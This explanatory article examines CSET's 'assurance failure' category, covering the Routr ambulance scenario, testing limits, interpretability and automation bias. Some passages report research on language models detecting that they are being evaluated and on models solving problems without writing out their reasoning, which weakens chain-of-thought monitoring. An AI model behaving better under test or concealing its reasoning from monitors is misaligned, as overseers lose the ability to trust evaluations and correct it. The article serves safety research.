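# Assurance failures: CSET's category of AI accidents in which people cannot oversee the system

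## What CSET means by an assurance failure

An assurance failure is an accident in which people could not adequately monitor or control an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it was running. The category comes from *AI Accidents*, a July 2021 policy brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Arnold and Toner were writing about accidents rather than deliberate misuse, and proposed that unexpected failures often fit one of three descriptions.

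In CSET's usage, an assurance failure occurs when an AI system "cannot be adequately monitored or controlled during operation". CSET's robustness and specification categories describe what the software does. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction, as when a missile-defence program mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a series of launches and fires interceptors at it. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended, as when navigation apps route drivers onto clear roads in a neighbourhood that a wildfire has emptied. Assurance concerns what people can do about the system's behaviour, and most of the difficulty with the category comes from that difference.

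### The Routr scenario

Arnold and Toner illustrate the category with a story titled "Ambulance chaos". During a bad flu season, New York City's hospitals adopt Routr, a machine learning platform that learned its behavior from terabytes of past occupancy records instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Routr uses reports from first responders, health agencies and hospitals to steer emergency calls away from hospitals that could soon fill up. Through November and December it works so well that the city has spare beds even as cases rise sharply. But as January 1 begins, Routr starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. By morning those hospitals are overwhelmed, and patients are suffering and some are dying in ambulances stuck in traffic outside.

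State investigators later find that the human dispatchers saw the odd pattern as it unfolded and did not step in. One dispatcher explains that the system "had made weird decisions before that always turned out to be ...".

Arnold and Toner call their scenarios "fictional, but plausible", and they name two inspirations for this one. The first is *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Paul Scharre wrote in 2016 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighter jets, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew the line was there, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. The second is an article on navigation apps by Jane Macfarlane in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to the summary in Techdirt's *Why Navigation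 Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019), such apps can cause serious trouble even when they work as designed.

Arnold and Toner drew on both inspirations for the software's part in the scenario, and on separate research into how people overtrust machines for the dispatchers' part. There is therefore evidence for each part of the scenario, but Arnold and Toner invented the combination.

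### How oversight runs out

The dispatchers appear late in a longer argument that the means of keeping an AI system in check fail one after another. Engineers could validate many older automated systems, which meant showing by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis that the system would behave within acceptable bounds. A modern AI system performs millions or billions of calculations behind every action, so there are too many possibilities to test. Companies often check a small sample of decisions by hand instead, which may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

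Knowing why a system acts as it does would help people predict how it will act in cases they have not tested. But the inner workings of machine learning models are often hard to explain in the familiar terms of logic and motivation, which is called the "black box" problem. In a CSET paper, Rudner and Toner (2021) therefore present interpretability, the study of how to understand a model's decisions, as a means to assurance.

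Even if researchers deciphered how a system works, it would still have to convey what matters, clearly and consistently, to the people watching it, and designers have struggled to build such displays even for simpler machines. Operators who do not understand a system but see it work reliably also tend to stop watching it closely, or they notice something wrong and let it pass. Those who do want to intervene may be unable to, because the system acts in microseconds, its interface gets in the way, or it resists control, whether by design or as a result of training. Arnold and Toner imagine an airliner descending into Dallas whose autopilot banks hard after a wiring fault. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a "smart stabilization" feature, which damps all sudden inputs, weakens theirs, and the plane crashes into a hotel.

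Testing and inspection mostly happen before a system enters service, while displays, trust and the means of intervention matter once it is running. The definition mentions only operation, so read literally, it does not count a system as an assurance failure merely because nobody can test it fully or understand how it works. Those gaps explain why faults survive into service and why operators have so little information when one appears.

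### Three wordings of one idea

Arnold and Toner credit the three-part scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ortega and Maini set it out in September 2018 in the first post on the team's research blog. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the post on the forum LessWrong and quoted its aim, "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", and its caveat that the team's views would evolve.

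The definition of assurance has gone through three versions, which classify some ordinary cases differently. For Ortega and Maini, assurance meant that people can understand and control an AI system. In CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, the overview paper to which Arnold and Toner refer readers for more detail, it means that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system. This version omits control, and the paper explicitly leaves aside how to train operators to work with AI. The 2021 brief restores control, replaces understanding with monitoring, and applies the definition to a system in operation.

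| Situation | Ortega and Maini: understand and control | CSET's overview: analyze and understand | Arnold and Toner: monitor or control in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the program's decisions, but staff can stop it | Included | Included | Included only if staff cannot tell when to stop it |
| Staff can follow the program's rules, but it acts too fast for them to stop it | Included | Not included | Included |
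| Staff could follow and stop the program, but they have ceased to watch it | Doubtful | Not included | Included, to judge by the examples |

Inattentive operators are the hardest case. Arnold and Toner plainly mean to include them, since they list psychological barriers alongside technical ones. In another of their assurance scenarios, a tanker's captains have begun to skip the human lookout because the ship's vision system is so good. But a literal reading of "cannot" would exclude the Routr dispatchers, who saw the pattern and were apparently free to override it, so the category is consistent only if the word also covers people who predictably will not oversee the system.

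Ortega and Maini were dividing up a research field, and they used "assurance" for a property that researchers should try to give AI systems. Arnold and Toner turned the absence of that property into a type of accident. This is an odd use of "accident", because people generally don't notice that the property is missing until something else goes wrong.

### A cause, or a missing barrier?

In Routr, the accident begins when the software malfunctions at the turn of the year, and the dispatchers, who should have been the safeguard, don't act. Arnold and Toner don't explain the malfunction, but if the software wasn't prepared for the new date, as the F-22 precedent suggests, the accident is also a robustness failure.

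All the examples show this overlap. The tanker's vision system has already failed to sound an alarm by the time anyone misses the lookout, and the autopilot near Dallas is reacting to a false reading. Several of the scenarios that Arnold and Toner file under robustness also involve a failure of oversight. In one, a windstorm knocks out sensors at a chemical plant, the control system still reads "safe", and operators who have learned to trust it leave the exhaust vents open while chlorine gas escapes. With a slight change of emphasis, this scenario could be grouped with Routr.

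Poor oversight can be seen as part of the cause of an accident, even though it does no harm unless something else goes wrong. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) sets the three categories beside a distinction from the sociologist Charles Perrow that supports this view. Perrow calls trouble confined to a part or unit an incident, and calls it an accident when it damages a subsystem or the whole system. By this definition, a bad routing decision is only an incident. It became an accident because nothing in the larger arrangement of software, dispatchers and ambulances caught it, and that failure is as much a part of the explanation as the bug.

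The best reply, though, is that the trigger and the safeguard need different remedies. If Routr's programmers correct its handling of dates, they prevent one malfunction, but the dispatchers will be just as deferential during the next. Better alarms, or a rule that dispatchers must query any sudden concentration of calls, would not fix the date bug but would limit the damage from it and from bugs nobody has found. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same choice with the example of fire. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard by removing fuel and sources of ignition. If that is impossible or not enough, they add a suppression system, and must then worry about it failing.

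Scharre gives the human operator this second role. A person supervising an autonomous system often learns of a failure only after it has begun, and so serves as a fail-safe who limits the harm. The harm the system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. Routr's dispatchers had from midnight to morning to correct theirs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes research on "robustness", which is about withstanding hazards, from research on "monitoring", which is about identifying them.

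The reply is sound, but it is a better argument for asking two questions about each accident than for sorting accidents into two categories. If the remedies differ, an investigator should ask of every accident both what triggered it and what should have stopped it, and has no reason to choose between the answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes this approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Its framework covers three kinds of factors that can contribute to a single incident: design and development choices, circumstances such as the tools the agent can use, and cognitive errors. Design choices and circumstances can still be hard to tell apart.

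### The engineers' older sense

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear shutdown systems would say that Routr's assurance failure happened before January 1. In their field, assurance means justified confidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it in a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence a system deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the standard form, the assurance case. It consists of claims about a system and its surroundings, evidence from observations, measurements or experiments, and an argument that links these to one main claim, for instance that the system is safe enough to use.

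Assurance in this sense depends on whether people had good reason to rely on a system when they put it into service. A system can therefore lack assurance for years without harming anyone, and one with a strong assurance case can still fail, because the case gives high confidence, not certainty. For Routr, the engineer would want evidence that dispatchers would notice a misrouting and overrule it. If the hospitals had looked for this evidence, they might have discovered by December that the dispatchers they relied on as a safeguard had grown used to being wrong about the machine.

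Bloomfield and Rushby add that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of a system's critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can assure by conventional methods. The human supervisor in CSET's scenarios acts as such a guard but has passed no comparable examination.

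### Six mechanisms in place of three categories

In October 2025 another CSET researcher, Hoffmann, proposed a new classification in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. It drew on real cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that then held more than 1,200 reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. CSET already had a taxonomy for the database, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) places it among schemes that classify the harm an incident caused rather than why the incident occurred. To study why incidents occur, Hoffmann examined more than 200 that CSET had annotated earlier, traced the "chain of harm" (the series of events between a system's deployment and the injury), and looked for recurring patterns.

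This produced six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of systems built for other purposes, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: "AI failures", meaning errors, malfunctions and bias; "failures of human oversight", in which a human-machine team fails; and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because someone put it in the wrong setting.

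The annotated incidents were not a random selection, and the database had grown by more than half since annotation began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. The counts for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because one incident can involve several. Routr, for example, would count under both poor model performance and failed oversight. Hoffmann warns that these two occur together and that the mechanisms are less clear-cut in practice than in theory.

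The 89 cases include only incidents that reached the database, which depends on journalism and favours events that attract attention. Oversight failures may well be more underreported than malfunctions, since a reporter can often establish that a program gave a wrong answer but needs an inside account to learn what its supervisor saw and ignored. More recently, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on this database, which by then held 1,505 records, and a second repository to assemble 695 incidents in which the problem arose between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. This category is broader than failed oversight because many of those people had no duty to supervise anything.

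Hoffmann's scheme splits the assurance category in two, following a distinction already visible in Arnold and Toner's argument. Inattentive or powerless supervisors now have a separate heading, which also covers people whose institutions make it risky to overrule a machine. Inadequate testing goes under AI failures, where Hoffmann returns to the engineering sense of "assurance" and writes of "assurance practices" that are too weak or that companies do not apply. Hoffmann argues that performance standards and testing protocols can reduce AI failures but do nothing about the limits of human oversight.

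## Why testing and inspection leave gaps

Arnold and Toner warn that spot checks give no confidence about extreme cases, and a short calculation puts numbers on this. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its decisions, and testers check n decisions picked at random. The chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they find none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms, and approximating ln(1 − p) as −p for small p, gives p ≈ 3/n, so a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 3/n.

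After 3,000 clean tests, the system may still fail as often as once in every 1,000 decisions. If it makes a million decisions a day, that is up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the testers have no evidence that it is. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take three million clean tests. At a minute per decision, one person working full time would need about 25 years to check them.

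The formula also assumes that the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. Routr's fault appeared only when the year changed. If the hospitals had checked 3,000 of its decisions in December and found nothing wrong, they would have had good evidence about its reliability that month, but checking another million December decisions would not have revealed the fault. The formula also ignores whether failures cluster. A thousand misrouted calls spread over a year might do little damage, while the same number in one night could overwhelm a few hospitals in Queens.

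Tests of language models can also differ from real use because the model may detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that detects a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does behave better, a clean record describes only its behaviour under test, however many tests it passes.

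### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Someone who asks it once will almost certainly see a safe answer and record a pass. Testers can learn more from a small sample if they also record how close each test came to failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will produce an unwanted behavior in response to each test question. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the sample of questions gets bigger. The researchers therefore extend the trend to the number of questions the model will face in use. They were able to forecast several kinds of bad behavior, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to about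 a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

This partly solves the problem of sample size. It still assumes that tests resemble use, because the trend holds only if later questions come from the same population as the test questions. The testers must also decide in advance which behavior to look for. Such a method would have warned Routr's testers only if they had thought to try dates in the new year.

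### Systems that a person can read

When engineers cannot test every case, they may be able to read the system and work out what it will do. CSET's March 2021 explainer on interpretability, by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, begins with systems that can be understood this way. A simplified rule-based autopilot, for example, is a list of instructions. One rule raises the nose when it falls, and another levels the wings when the plane tips to one side. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can trace which condition triggered which action.

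Some systems that learn from data are readable too. A linear model multiplies each input by a number, called a parameter, and adds up the results. Rudner and Toner imagine one that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. If the parameter for age is much higher than the one for schooling, they write, the model treats age as the more important determinant of salary.

That inference is wrong as a general rule. Take the model

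salary = 500 × age + 3,000 × years of schooling.

By the explainer's reasoning, schooling is the more important variable when age is measured in years, but age is more important when it is measured in decades, because its coefficient rises from 500 to 5,000 and exceeds schooling's 3,000. Both versions of the model make the same predictions. For example, a 50-year-old with 16 years of schooling gets a predicted salary of 25,000 + 48,000 = 73,000 in each.

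A better comparison multiplies each coefficient by how much its variable differs among the people concerned. If ages run from 25 to 65, age can change the prediction by 20,000. If schooling runs from 10 to 18 years, it can change the prediction by 24,000, so the two matter about equally. In a firm where everyone has equal schooling, schooling accounts for none of the differences in predicted salary. So even with the simplest models, the reader has to know the units and the population as well as the parameters.

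A linear model attaches each parameter to one input, so this correction takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A deep neural network has millions of parameters or more, and each affects the result only in combination with many others, so none has an obvious meaning on its own. These combinations also let the network represent patterns that a linear model can't, such as those that distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs.

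Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for such a network, because researchers understand its mathematical operations and can look at every parameter. But researchers can't easily connect those parameters to the things people care about, such as why the model mistook a particular cat for a dog. Giving inspectors full access to a model therefore does not by itself enable them to understand it.

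### Saliency maps and generated images

One of the two popular tools the explainer describes is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's classification of it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman reasoned in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that for small changes to a given image, even a very complicated network behaves roughly like a linear model, with something like a separate coefficient for each pixel.

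To find these coefficients, the researcher feeds the photograph to the network and calculates the gradient of the score for one class, say "dog". The gradient measures how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Back-propagation, which is used to adjust a network's parameters during training, gives all these values in one pass while the parameters stay fixed. The researcher then drops the plus and minus signs, because a strong effect in either direction counts. A color image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the researcher keeps only the largest. These values are plotted at the positions of the original pixels to form a map that is brightest where the score is most sensitive to changes in the image.

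The maps contain real information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had learned only from labels naming the object in each picture. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from examples of where objects were.

The explainer reprints some of these maps and points out that the dog's own pixels matter most when the model classifies a dog, whereas the ocean contributes to the classification of a sailboat. An engineer might suspect from this that the model would miss a sailboat on a trailer. The map can't show whether that suspicion is right, because the gradient describes tiny changes to one photograph and a trailer in a car park is a very large change. More generally, Rudner and Toner point out that saliency maps do not help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome.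 The map in this example is useful for suggesting tests that someone still has to run.

Feature visualization, the explainer's other tool, starts from a blank image instead of a photograph. The researcher picks a class or a single neuron (a small unit inside the network that outputs one number), then uses back-propagation to find which small pixel changes would raise the class score or the neuron's output. The researcher makes those changes and repeats the process many times, with a penalty that discourages extreme pixel values. The final image shows roughly what the class or neuron responds to most strongly. In the explainer's examples, neurons in early layers respond to lines, those in middle layers to textures and patterns, and those in later layers to objects.

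Such pictures show roughly how a network builds up a classification, but according to Rudner and Toner they do not help an operator judge whether the classification is likely to be accurate, fair or reliable. A network may have a neuron that responds strongly to dogs' muzzles and still get one breed wrong half the time.

An earlier experiment had already shown that some saliency methods did not even describe the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise because the labels had no real connection to the pictures. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

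Simonyan and colleagues' plain gradient maps passed the test, as did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the parameters. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without having learned anything. People had found the maps convincing because they traced the object's outline, which was already visible in the photograph.

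Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the image itself, and a viewer could still make out a bird in its map after the researchers had randomised much of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken a meaningless map for a good one. Even a map that passes the checks may be wrong, because the checks show only that it depends on the network and the data, not that it describes them correctly.

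### The case for simpler models

Rudner and Toner conclude that existing methods are not satisfactory and that it is unclear when, or even if, anyone will deploy truly interpretable deep learning systems. They write that until then, the best option may be to use simpler models whenever possible. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for simpler models more forcefully in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

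Rudin argues that an explanation of a black-box model is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can't be right everywhere, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are. Rudin also argues that simpler models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or number of past offences. In one example, a few short rules predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used.

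Nobody has built a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that can hold a conversation, write software or summarise a contract as today's general-purpose systems do. Anyone who wants a system for these tasks has to use one that people can't fully read.

The objection limits Rudin's argument but doesn't refute it. Many high-stakes decisions still rely on structured data, and the fact that capable chatbots exist is no reason to let one decide who gets a loan. A simpler model seems worth trying for forecasting hospital occupancy, as Routr does. Arnold and Toner stipulate that Routr finds patterns no human could have recognized, so a simpler model might have done worse in December. The hospitals would have had to decide whether the extra beds were worth giving up a program that somebody could check.

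### What researchers can read now

More than five years later, the explainer's pessimism is better supported for whole systems than for their parts. It is also fairly well supported for the people meant to use explanations. In 2025 CSET published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a review of research on recommendation systems, which often give users reasons for their suggestions. Researchers tested whether they had built a system to their own specifications far more often than whether it worked as intended in the real world. They also used "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, a problem that Rudner and Toner had noted in the field. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* acknowledges that the results may not apply to other areas. But a literature review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a similar problem in explainable AI more widely, where most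 systems had not been validated with human users. This is a serious gap for assurance, because an accurate explanation is of little use if it doesn't help an operator spot a fault, and some explanations make over-trust worse.

Researchers have made more striking progress on the networks themselves. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic gave the standard reason for not studying single neurons, which is that many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the mixtures, and studied the results.

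In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata traces many apparent mixtures to how the neuron changed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

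A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more strictly. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is better evidence than a plausible label, since a wrong description would lead to wrong predictions. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several distinct meanings.

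Anthropic's research suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

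An engineer might understand every neuron a model uses, however, and still not be able to predict what the model will do next, because there are so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well as they did with all their neurons. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

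Inspection can still catch things that tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped to show how. The models scored worse on questions about the subject, so someone who relied on the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models. This is close to what Rudner and Toner hoped interpretability would provide, although the auditor was examining a model without time pressure, not supervising one in use.

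Developers have come to rely on monitoring the written reasoning of models at work, a method the explainer did not discuss. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI model can read it and step in. This is much easier than interpreting neurons, but it works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that important reasoning may increasingly be missing from the text. Models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing out their working, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in the properties that make models possible to monitor. In the accompanying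 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

The decline seems to come from models' general improvement rather than from a flaw that developers could simply fix. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic has changed its research plans partly for this reason. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

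Such monitors can't yet rely on readable neurons alone. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Those classifiers have the same problem as testing, because people have to supply the examples, which won't include a failure that nobody has imagined.

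## Why operators miss a failure or cannot stop it

A fault that escapes testing and inspection becomes a problem for whoever is running the system. To prevent an accident, they have to see the fault, take it seriously, and still have the time and means to act. Arnold and Toner list five conditions that they expect to make AI accidents more likely and more severe:

- competitive pressure
- complex systems whose parts depend on each other in opaque ways
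- systems that act too fast for people to intervene
- untrained or distracted users
- many copies of the same model in use at once

Fast systems and unprepared users weaken oversight directly. So does complexity, because one error is hard to spot among thousands of interacting sensors. Competitive pressure weakens oversight less directly, for example when a company in a hurry cuts operator training. Running many copies of a system mainly multiplies the damage, since a flaw in the software of a whole fleet of cars could make any of them crash. But it also makes the flaw harder to notice, because each driver sees only one car's mistakes.

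### Displays that hide the fault

Operators often know a system only through its display. In CSET's chemical-plant scenario, the display reads "safe" while chlorine escapes. A display can also hide a fault by showing too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study of accidents involving automation, explains this with the case of Air France Flight 447.

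In June 2009, ice on parts of a plane flying over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the plane into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. They did not recognise the stall even though a stall warning was sounding. So many other alerts were distracting them that they could hardly work out what was happening.

A clearer display alone might not have saved the plane. Automation had made stalls rare, and some analysts argued that pilots were losing the skills to handle them. When an autopilot handles all the routine flying, the crew must still take over in the hardest moments, with little practice for them.

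### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

Arnold and Toner's tanker scenario, "AI fails on the high seas", ends in an error of omission. On a foggy night off Florida, the ship's vision system sounds no alarm as the tanker nears semi-submerged debris. The captain holds course, and the debris tears open the hull, spilling carcinogenic chemicals. The captain's mistake is small compared with an earlier one, when captains began to skip the human lookout, who might have seen the debris. Arnold and Toner credit the idea to *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow's study of high-risk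 technologies, which covers accidents at sea.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a doubtful instruction from a robot. Each of 26 participants first followed a guide robot to a conference room, and half of them saw it perform badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and twice around in a circle. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through, and all 26 followed the robot.

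The researchers also tried other kinds of failure, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Most of the volunteers were students, and they may have avoided the hallway because of the smoke rather than because they trusted the robot. Still, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. Urgency may therefore have led the volunteers to overlook mistakes that would otherwise have made them distrust the robot.

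The systematic review *Automation bias* (2012), by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, estimated that wrong advice from a computer increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Of the 13,821 papers they searched, 74 met their criteria, mostly from healthcare and aviation. The estimate is a weighted result from four healthcare studies that compared people who received wrong advice with people who handled the same kind of case without it. Those with the advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), and those without it 172 times out of 407 (42%).

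The 42% matters as much as the increase because many people would have made the same mistake unaided, so an investigator can't assume that a faulty machine misled an operator who agreed with it. A cleaner measure is how often people abandon a right answer after consulting the system. In four other studies, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, the system also raised the share of right answers from 29% to 50%, so a hospital would have been better off with it despite the new errors. But we can't infer from an average like this what staff would do when the system was wrong about almost everything.

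People may be easier to mislead once they trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first 10 suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

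The experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they supervise a working product. The 2026 review suggests that current generative models could worsen the bias because their fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than is warranted, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Why distrust is no cure

An organisation might guard against too much trust by teaching its staff to be suspicious of the system. Kahn and colleagues compare two similar American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify a target and fire at it without human input, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. The Army favoured trusting the system. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and critics said its training relied on rote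 drills.

During the Iraq war in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. These operators were "in the loop", meaning the system needed a person's approval for each decision, but their approval did not work as a check.

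The Navy gave more weight to its sailors' judgement and taught them that parts of AEGIS could fail. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it, especially under extreme stress. Whether scepticism caused the mistake is less certain. The training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and they note that Navy researchers also pointed to the design of the AEGIS display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The case still shows that a disaster can happen even when the machine is correct and the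 crew has the final say.

More generally, distrust doesn't solve the problem because a wary operator may also reverse right answers. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and the operator reverses one answer in ten without being able to tell which are wrong. The operator corrects 0.5% of all answers (0.05 × 0.1) but spoils 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. Because right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, reversing answers improves accuracy only if the operator is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

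That threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad. If shooting down an airliner is much worse than wrongly holding fire, much weaker doubts should be enough for an operator to refuse to fire. But the Vincennes crew had reason to fear waiting, because an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

### When attention lapses

A driver using a partly automated car is "on the loop", which means watching a system that acts by itself and stepping in when necessary. Hoffmann points out that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. Studies in Goddard's review found that people monitored a system less well when it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and sometimes did better with a less reliable one because they kept paying attention.

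Even a senior insider can stop paying attention. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system shortly before its first fatal American crash in 2016. He praised the system in an email and admitted to driving past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In the crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

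The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Designers should plan for inattention because it is foreseeable. NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent and could suspend a driver's use of the automatic steering after repeated inattention. According to Kahn and colleagues, it came without training, and users could ignore its safety features.

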